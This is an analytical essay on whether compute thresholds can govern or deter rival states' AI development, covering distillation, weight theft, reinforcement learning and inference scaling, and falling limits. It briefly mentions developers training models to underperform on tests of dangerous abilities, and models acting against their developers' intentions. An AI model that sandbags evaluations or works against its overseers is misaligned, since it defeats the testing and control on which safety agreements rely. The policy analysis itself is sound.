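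In 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This anecdote suggests that people inside the industry expect distillation to save time, but it doesn't show how much.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls. The estimate doesn't separate the effects of the two, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from stopping either. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren, whose company Zyphra also distills, expects a crackdown on distillation to achieve less. Beren thinks Chinese developers distill because it is cheaper than paying human experts, whom they could hire at home if necessary. Beren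 also thinks distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Stolen and published weights

Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without any pretraining. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* points out that the weights are just a large file. At four bits per parameter, a model of K3's size would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. About 18 H100s could hold it in memory, and a few more would be enough to run it. These chips would draw less power than a small office building, and their owner would not have crossed even a training compute threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

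Theft also avoids the delay in distillation, because a thief can take a model before its developer releases it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Even if that is true, the Party may not have copied any weights, since an informant or a compromised computer doesn't necessarily give access to them. A successful theft would give the thief a model as good as the victim's best at the time, and the victim might not know.

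Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect without the secrecy. Moonshot has published K3's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1's. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. As long as developers keep publishing, any state can therefore have a model about four months behind the frontier without doing any pretraining. A deterrent threat has to come before the weights are published, because no government can recall a file that people around the world have downloaded.

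Distilled abilities also spread further when developers publish their models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that Chinese military and public security projects use models built partly by distilling Western ones. A military can therefore benefit from an American training run without training a large model itself or approaching an American company.

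### Counting inherited compute

A threshold could try to cover distillation by counting inherited compute, the operations that went into a model's teacher models. The American agencies already make an informal version of this argument in their advisory, which calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

The compute total for the largest Qwen student depends on how much of the earlier models' compute is included. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, so R1 needed about 3×10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to write 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's rough guess for OpenAI's o1 implies that training GPT-4o, which the agencies say DeepSeek also distilled, took about 4×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

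| What counts | Running total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training on R1's answers | 7.7×10<sup>20</sup> |
| Generating those answers | 1.1×10<sup>21</sup> |
| Pretraining the student | 3.5×10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training R1 | 7.5×10<sup>24</sup> |
| Training GPT-4o, if DeepSeek used its answers | 4.8×10<sup>25</sup> |

Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the student would be legal or illegal depending on whether a disputed American allegation is true.

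The European Union's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Read literally, it includes the compute that produced R1's answers but not the compute that trained R1, which adds less than a ten-thousandth to the student's total. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Distilling R1 into the student took about 1/4,500 of the compute used to pretrain the student. These rules are reasonable in a law that can also hold the original developer responsible, but as a trigger for deterrence they would let a rival state inherit nearly all of a model's training compute without it being counted.

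Aguirre's definition has the opposite problem because it includes the teacher's own training. If a developer used a single answer from a model that took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train, the whole 10<sup>27</sup> would count. Dividing the teacher's compute among all its answers doesn't help much. If R1 had written 4 trillion tokens in total, the student's 4 billion would carry only a thousandth of R1's compute, or 4×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The count would also be circular between countries, since prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

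A more sensible measure would be the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without distillation. CNAS explains why outsiders can't measure this for a Chinese model. They would have to train the same starting model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, but they have neither the model nor the data, and the runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test scores doesn't show how much distillation helped, because a company that concentrated on coding and science would show the same strengths as one that distilled them.

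Satellites and power meters can't detect distillation, because a few hours of training on distilled answers looks like any other work. The best evidence is in the records of the company that runs the teacher, the model that produced the answers. These records are incomplete when customers reach the same model through several cloud companies, and if a developer runs a published teacher on its own chips, no other company has any record of the answers. Washington can ask Anthropic and OpenAI what Chinese companies took, but Beijing has no comparable way to learn how much an American company distilled from its own unreleased models.

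## Post-training and inference outside the limit

A state that already has a capable model, whether it trained the model or downloaded it, can get better results from it in two ways that a limit on pretraining does not cover. It can train the model further by reinforcement learning, or let it use more computing on each task.

### Why reinforcement learning is mostly generation

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from graded attempts at a task. The grader may be a simple program that checks an answer or runs some code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that a model may generate over a million tokens in one attempt at a hard task and get back less than one bit of information, because the grade shows only success or failure. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every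 token.

Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. Generation can still take more chip time, because a model generates one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. If generation runs at 5% utilization and training at 30%, each token takes twice as much chip time to generate as to train on (2 ÷ 0.05 = 40, against 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20). If the developer also discards half the attempts, for example because the task was too easy to teach the model anything, generation takes 80% of the chip time.

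Generation is easy to spread over many sites. Each site needs a copy of the current model and sends back only text, and a million tokens of text take up a few megabytes. Sending out the updated model takes longer, about 27 minutes for a trillion parameters at 8 bits each over a 5-gigabit-per-second link, but the sites can keep using the previous version in the meantime. The startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, using chips that outside contributors supplied. Sites that only generate attempts would look much like sites that serve customers.

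### How large the stage has become

Few developers publish how they divide training compute, but the figures that exist show a steep rise:

| Model | Year | Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models | 2024 | About 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | About 5%, in chip-hours |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About equal |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | More than pretraining |

The first figure comes from Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*. For Grok 4, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) relies on reports that xAI used roughly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on post-training. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed the last figure after scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model. Counting only pretraining would have missed more than half the compute.

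Total training compute may also be lower than many people assume. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). David Sacks had put the leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If McCandlish is right, a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would not have covered most of Anthropic's releases that year.

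### What it adds

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic produced some of the best evidence on how much capability comes after pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss, or prediction error, of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

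Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that such a limit would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects Kaplan's figures, which set loss beside Anthropic's own index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
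| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and it has the lowest loss in the table. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kourabi and Patel (2026) trace OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series to the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and credit post-training with 18 months of improvement.

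In the example in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came partly from the extra training itself, but more from longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning taught the model to reason about 30 times longer before answering, which takes additional compute for every question.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports two further objections from Kaplan. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A company that could not do more pretraining would also do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

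OpenAI's experience in August 2026 supports the prediction that companies would shift their chips. After it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) found that about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. A government that stopped a rival's pretraining should expect most of the chips to be used for something else soon afterwards.

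### The separate limit on post-training

MIRI's draft agreement bans post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to try to close this gap for models trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the agreement's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could not stop people from running these models, but think it could prevent large modifications to them.

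The limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is a thousandth of what xAI reportedly used on Grok 4. At 10% utilization, an H100 completes about 1.7×10<sup>19</sup> operations a day in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the 16 H100s that the agreement allows outside monitored facilities would take a year to reach the limit, while 1,000 H100s, drawing about a megawatt, would take six days.

Some important work would still fit under the limit. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or between 2.6×10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 5% to 20% utilization. A state could therefore repeat an effort of about that size, starting from a much better published model. The run would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but a secret one would be far too small to find by satellite.

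MIRI acknowledges that researchers understand the gains from post-training and inference much less well than those from pretraining. The draft agreement also leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. Scher and colleagues focused on training because controls on inference would be more invasive, and they warn that a method that made much better use of inference could endanger the agreement.

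### More computing for each answer

A model can use extra inference by reasoning for longer, by making many attempts and choosing among them, or by working as a group of agents that divide up a task. In 2024, OpenAI published some of the first measurements of its effect for two early reasoning models, using a mathematics competition (the AIME) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI).

| Model and test | Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
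|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME | 1 | 74% |
| o1, AIME | 64, taking the commonest answer | 83% |
| o1, AIME | 1,000, using a model to choose | 93% |
| o3, ARC-AGI | 6 | 76% |
| o3, ARC-AGI | 1,024 | 88% |

GPT-4o solved about 12% of the same AIME problems. The curves rise, but each further gain takes a lot more computing. For example, o3 used about 170 times as much to solve another 12% of the puzzles.

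Research that Ord cites found that ten times more inference can improve results as much as three to ten times more pretraining, but that the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that this ceiling has recently risen. Models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving at about the longest reasoning they had practiced in training. For example, a model trained on attempts of up to 100,000 tokens would not do better with a million. Some newer models keep improving well beyond the length they trained on, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Tillman dates this change to roughly the past year and thinks it may so far apply only in some fields, most likely those where a model can recognize partial progress, such as mathematics and hacking.

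If so, a government can no longer learn what a rival's model can do by testing it in ordinary use. The rival could use thousands of times more compute on one important problem and get results that no test had shown.

### What Ord expects for compute thresholds

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> by using 10,000 times as much inference. This thousandfold difference in training compute falls within the wide range implied by the exchange rate above, at which 10,000 times as much inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much pretraining, as long as performance kept rising.

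The total compute needed depends on how many problems require this much inference. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and normally writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem. With 10,000 times as much inference, it writes 100 million tokens, which takes 2×10<sup>19</sup> operations, or 28 hours on one H100 at 10% utilization. A laboratory would need about 1,200 H100s to treat 1,000 problems a day this way, and nearly 1.2 million to treat a million a day. A state that wanted to design one weapon or find a few software flaws could therefore stay far below any training limit, but one that wanted to transform its economy would need far more compute.

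Ord argues that if each task takes 100 times more inference, a given cluster can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so a new model has less effect on the day it is ready. He adds that stolen or published weights are less useful to anyone who can't run them at scale, though they remain dangerous for a few high-value tasks. He also expects governments to learn less by watching the largest data centers, because inference can take place in many separate buildings.

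The first version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) predicted that rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance by training thresholds. By October 2025, Ord thought it would complicate these thresholds rather than derail them. One reason is that models with the most training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that used a lot of compute. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for models that developers have specially trained to use a lot of inference. An outside government would have trouble applying this second threshold because it would need to know how its rival had trained the model.

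Epoch AI agrees with much of this but expects the burden of inference to fade sooner than Ord does, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. It also notes that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that no amount of inference could have achieved before. A state therefore can't always use more inference in place of reinforcement learning.

Ord also considers a developer that uses extra inference during training. The developer has a model work on problems with far more computing than usual, distills its answers into a new version that doesn't need the extra computing, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in much this way, and within 72 hours it was winning by 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. When Ord wrote, no laboratory was known to have made the method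 work on this scale for language models. If one did, its models could improve rapidly inside existing data centers without any release to alert outsiders.

### How many copies a cluster can run

A cluster's speed determines how many copies of a finished model it can run at once:

copies = (chips × peak speed × utilization) ÷ (2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second)

The 96,000 H100s that could complete 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 120 days perform 1.92×10<sup>19</sup> operations a second at 10% utilization. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 2×10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, so the cluster produces 96 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person types, the cluster can run 1.9 million copies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also estimated that a training cluster could run "millions"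 of copies.

| Cluster | Copies | If each task takes 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters | 320 | 3 |
| 10,000, the estimated detection floor | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 96,000 | 1.9 million | 19,000 |
| 1.1 million, about the size of Colossus 2 | 22 million | 220,000 |

The last column gives the number of copies that could do the same work at the same pace. All the figures would halve at 5% utilization and double at 20%. They are probably too high for agents that read long documents, because the calculation leaves out the compute used for reading. It also assumes 20 copies on each H100, whose 80 gigabytes of memory must hold part of the model and every copy's recent text.

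Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. A cluster at the detection floor could therefore run more AI researchers than there are human ones, if the model were good enough. By this arithmetic, a fleet of 10,000 AI researchers, the kind of project that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter, could run on 500 chips, or on 50,000 chips if each researcher needed 100 times more inference. Five hundred chips draw about half a megawatt, so the fleet itself might fall below even a very low hardware threshold.

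But researchers also need chips for experiments. A state with 500 chips could run 10,000 AI researchers and have almost no chips left to test their ideas. They might still find improvements that show up in very small experiments or that need only careful reasoning.

### What agents do at the leading laboratories

OpenAI's September report gives some idea of how close this is. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the August figure as more than three days of research output, but it measures the agents' running time, which could include failed work.

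Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. In mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at list prices. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), put the figure at $2,400. That is consistent with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

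The agents' success is much less even. In October they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they succeeded at, people had to step in at least once. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

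So the leading laboratories have many AI research assistants, but not yet an autonomous fleet. Even so, the change is a problem for a trigger based on training runs, because agents took on much more of OpenAI's research within a few months, and the company could have given them more chips by moving capacity from customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. If a rival government believed those figures, it would find them more useful than another satellite image.

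### Why these uses still need chips

Reinforcement learning needs more chips than pretraining to complete the same number of operations in the same time. At 10% utilization, a stage of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 48,000 H100s for 120 days. Pretraining at 50% utilization would complete five times as many operations on the same chips in that time. The reinforcement learning would therefore count as one-fifth the size of the pretraining under a FLOP limit, but as the same size under a limit on chips.

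As with pretraining, a state could get around a cluster limit by splitting those 48,000 chips among five sites, each just under the detection floor, but it would still need all the chips. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that frontier post-training is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining did around 2023. Small groups may therefore find it harder to keep up than they did when DeepSeek trained R1.

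A country's stock of chips also limits how much inference it can do, however it divides the work among buildings. With a million H100-equivalents, it can run about 20 million copies of the model in the example, or do the work of 200,000 if each task needs 100 times more inference. But any country with enough chips to offer ordinary AI services could also run 10,000 research agents. A limit on its stock would slow automated research mainly by leaving the agents fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as agents remove the other bottlenecks.

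## Whether thresholds must keep falling

A threshold in FLOP, chips or megawatts is a proxy for an ability that a government doesn't want a rival's AI to have. As methods improve, the rival needs less compute to reach that ability, so the threshold has to fall at the same rate to keep covering it. But the lower the threshold, the harder it is to find the projects that cross it.

### How soon a falling limit reaches the detection floor

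Suppose a limit starts at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and let g again be the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. A site at the estimated detection floor of 10 megawatts can now complete about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 120 days. That amount will grow, because AI chips get about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI.

limit after t years = 10<sup>27</sup> ÷ g<sup>t</sup>

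work of a 10-megawatt site in 120 days = 10<sup>26</sup> × 1.4<sup>t</sup>

| Years from now | Limit if g = 3 | Limit if g = 10 | Work of a 10-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3×10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.4×10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1×10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2×10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7×10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.7×10<sup>26</sup> |

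If chips stopped improving, a barely detectable site could break the limit after about two years if g is 3, and after one year if g is 10. If chips kept improving, it could do so after about 19 months if g is 3, and after about ten months if g is 10. By the third year, such a site could break the limit in 16 days if g is 3, and in about ten hours if g is 10.

A patient state could break the limit sooner by running its site for a year instead of 120 days. A run of that length would become enough to break the limit after about ten months if g is 3 and five months if g is 10. But a hidden site benefits from hardware progress only if its owner keeps replacing the chips, which would be difficult if governments tracked every new one.

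A limit in megawatts has to fall faster than a limit in FLOP, because each megawatt also supports more computation every year. It would have to fall 4.2-fold a year if g is 3 and 14-fold if g is 10. A threshold of one gigawatt would reach 10 megawatts in a little over three years at the slower rate and in 21 months at the faster one. A limit in H100-equivalents doesn't need this extra reduction, because it already accounts for chip speed.

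### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the limit falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before the other two parts of enforcement, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones. Those two cost more as more states and companies become able to break the limit, but they still work, and inspectors can cut a facility's power if they lose confidence in its monitoring.

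The search also has to cover far more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If g is 10, inspectors would have to expand their checks from the smaller group to the larger one in about 21 months.

Tracking new chips well before the limit gets low would leave fewer hidden chips to find. A state that relies on threats alone has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on the part of enforcement that fails first.

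The limit would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters would fall to a single H100 in two and a half years if g is 3 and in 14 months if g is 10.

### Four ways to move the limit

**A fixed annual schedule.** A treaty could divide the limit by three every January. Neither side could block the next reduction, and checking compliance would be no harder than for any other limit of the same size. Agreeing on the rate would be difficult. After three years, a limit that falls threefold a year would be 37 times as high as one that started at the same level and fell tenfold a year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a related idea of stating the limit in "effective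 compute" and indexing it to a particular year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. That would also require an agreed measure of algorithmic efficiency, which does not exist. A developer could exploit a schedule by finishing its largest run in December. A state with a secret method much more efficient than the schedule assumed could obey every limit and still build what the treaty was meant to prevent.

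**Periodic review.** Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body can lower the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Rivals are more likely to accept this than an automatic schedule because each keeps a veto, but whichever benefits from delay can use its veto to keep the limits high. A treaty could instead lower the limits every year unless both sides agree to hold them. It should also set a date for each review. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey which found that American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

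**Tests of current models.** Scher and colleagues would require developers to hand over models from approved runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the technical body would adjust the limits based on tests of these models. If a new model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP performed like last year's models trained with 10<sup>24</sup>, the body would have evidence that g was about 10. The limits would then follow actual progress instead of a forecast, but both sides would have to accept the same tests, and no standard method exists. Developers might also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Approved runs may use only techniques on an official list, so the tests would reveal little about a method someone was keeping secret.

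**A share of the largest cluster.** Other states can check this limit most easily, because the largest sites are visible from space. But the record for power at a single site is doubling every ten months, so a limit set at a tenth of the record would rise from about 125 megawatts today to about 660 in two years. Over the same two years, the power needed for a fixed ability would fall 18-fold if g is 3 and almost 200-fold if g is 10. The leader could also raise the limit for everyone by building a larger site, and the rule would have to exempt that site because it would set the record and so exceed a tenth of it. The largest cluster is American, so China would have little reason to agree.

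A schedule that both sides could suspend, with tests to inform the decision, seems the most workable of these. But it needs a treaty and inspectors, which a government acting alone would not have.

### When legal sites become violations

Suppose the United States threatens to respond to any site that could complete 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 120 days, which takes about 96,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000, is just under that threshold. If the threshold falls threefold a year, Horinger will exceed it in about two months without adding any chips, or in less than one month if the threshold falls tenfold a year.

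The United States would then have to make China shut down a site that it had implicitly accepted two months earlier. This is compellence, which is harder than deterrence, and a falling threshold would require it repeatedly.

A falling threshold also weakens the promise that a threat depends on, which is that a state can keep its data centers safe by staying below the threshold. If a state expects the threshold to drop below the size of its existing sites, complying protects them only for a short time. It may do better to train its most ambitious model now, protect its sites against attack, or move some of its chips somewhere harder to find.

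Exempting existing sites would solve the political problem but not the technical one. If g is 10, Horinger's present chips will be able to do next year what would take ten such campuses today. A limit on training runs is fairer, because a site's owner can keep the building and train smaller models, but another state can't verify the size of those models from outside.

States have sometimes agreed to give up weapons they already had. As Scher and colleagues point out, the 1922 naval treaty required its members to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. In both cases, the parties negotiated the final level in advance. The two countries' 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests capped each explosion at 150 kilotons. That cap did not need regular reductions, because an explosion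 of 150 kilotons releases the same energy in any year. A compute threshold is different because a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP produces a more capable model every year.

### Starting with a very low limit

A treaty could avoid frequent reductions by starting with a limit much lower than necessary. This is partly why MIRI chose 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It says a training run of that size would cost about a million dollars. Several models that MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense took more compute than this to train, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

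MIRI's main reason is that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. It also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI finds it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research by itself within a couple of years. MIRI also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce a better model than it did when MIRI was writing.

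MIRI gave little weight to how easily others could monitor the limit, though it acknowledges that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on 1,000 chips. It calls its choice a gamble that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement began.

Starting at 10<sup>24</sup> instead of 10<sup>27</sup> gains about six years if g is 3 and three years if g is 10. Some of that margin is already gone, because Scher and colleagues based the 10<sup>24</sup> limit on the algorithms and leading models of mid-2025. Sixteen months after August 2025, an equally strict limit would be about 2.3×10<sup>23</sup> if g is 3, or 4.6×10<sup>22</sup> if g is 10. The lower figure is less than five times the level at which their draft starts requiring approval for a training run.

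A low limit makes sense in a treaty with inspectors, who can look for forbidden work in declared facilities. But it would be nearly useless as a trigger for threats, because outsiders could not see when a site had crossed it.

### Restricting research to slow the fall

If better algorithms force the limit down, governments could try to slow the research that produces them. Scher and colleagues propose this, although they recognize that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They worry that steady progress would gradually bring dangerous training within reach of small clusters, but they worry more about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the usual rate. A jump like that might give governments almost no warning that their limit had become too high, whereas steady progress would give them plenty.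 A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no hardware limit would cover it.

The restrictions would apply to the methods used to create frontier models, including model design, training algorithms and data selection. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology could be exempt. Governments would look for violations through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower reports. Inspectors would also check the code for each large training run, and an unapproved technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

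Even a fairly successful research ban might not gain much time. If it halved the pace of progress, so that two years of research achieved what one does now, a g of 10 would fall to about 3.2. A limit starting at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would then come within reach of a 10-megawatt site after about 19 months instead of ten. If the ban stopped algorithmic progress entirely, better chips alone would bring the limit within reach in a little under seven years. Governments would therefore have to control new chips as well as research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work how much a research ban would slow the fall in thresholds.

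The ban would also become harder to enforce as AI systems took over more of the research. Scher and colleagues count on few people being able to do frontier work, so that inspectors could interview many of them. Inspectors can't do the same with thousands of AI agents running in an ordinary data center. MIRI itself warns that research restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems that can do such research became widespread.

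Research restrictions are realistic only as part of an agreement that gives inspectors access to laboratories, because an outside government would rarely know about a secret algorithm.

### Leaving the limit where it is

The limit needs to fall only while the ability it stands for remains dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that regulators could raise or remove a threshold if people developed adequate protections, or if models of that size proved safe. For example, if software companies had already fixed the flaws that a model could find, governments would have less reason to stop another state from training one, but an automatic schedule would still lower the limit.

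Scher and colleagues don't think defenses will be enough. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may stay much cheaper than protection against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. For example, people might one day secure all critical computer systems, but AI models able to attack them would probably arrive first. These are good reasons not to raise a limit in the hope of future defenses, but they don't rule out keeping the limit where it is once tested defenses against a particular danger are in place.

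The case for a falling threshold is also weaker if a government mainly fears that its rival will get ahead. A model that would give one country a decisive advantage today may give it none in two years, when other countries have similar models. The important measure is then the gap between the two countries, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues. A threshold based on that gap might have to rise as both sides improve, so setting it as a share of the largest cluster looks more sensible. But a government that also fears losing control of AI, or terrorists using it, can't rely on a rising threshold, because the same ability remains dangerous however many countries have it.

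### Domestic thresholds face pressure to rise

Governments that regulate their own companies mostly face demands to raise their compute thresholds. They use these thresholds to single out the most advanced models, but more models cross any fixed threshold as developers spend more on training. In 2017 only two models had taken more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and the count has since passed 200, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

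| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Who can revise it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | A state agency recommends changes | In force, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
| President Biden's 2023 order | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Secretary of Commerce | Revoked by President Trump |

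The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk," and its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption.

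The Commission can change the threshold by itself but has been slow to do so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, although dozens of models were likely to pass 10<sup>25</sup> in the coming months. EU lawmakers amended the Act that May to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

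Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

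The AI Act lists better algorithms as a reason to adjust the threshold. Alone, they would justify a lower number, since a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did when the EU chose the threshold. France and Germany want a higher one because they care more about who has to comply. The Commission can partly avoid this conflict by designating individual models below the threshold if they are as capable as those above it, but a foreign government that sees only a data center can't single out models by capability.

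California's law covers developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its strictest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year because more developers could come under the law as computing improves and investment continues. The department's first recommendations are due in January (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier."

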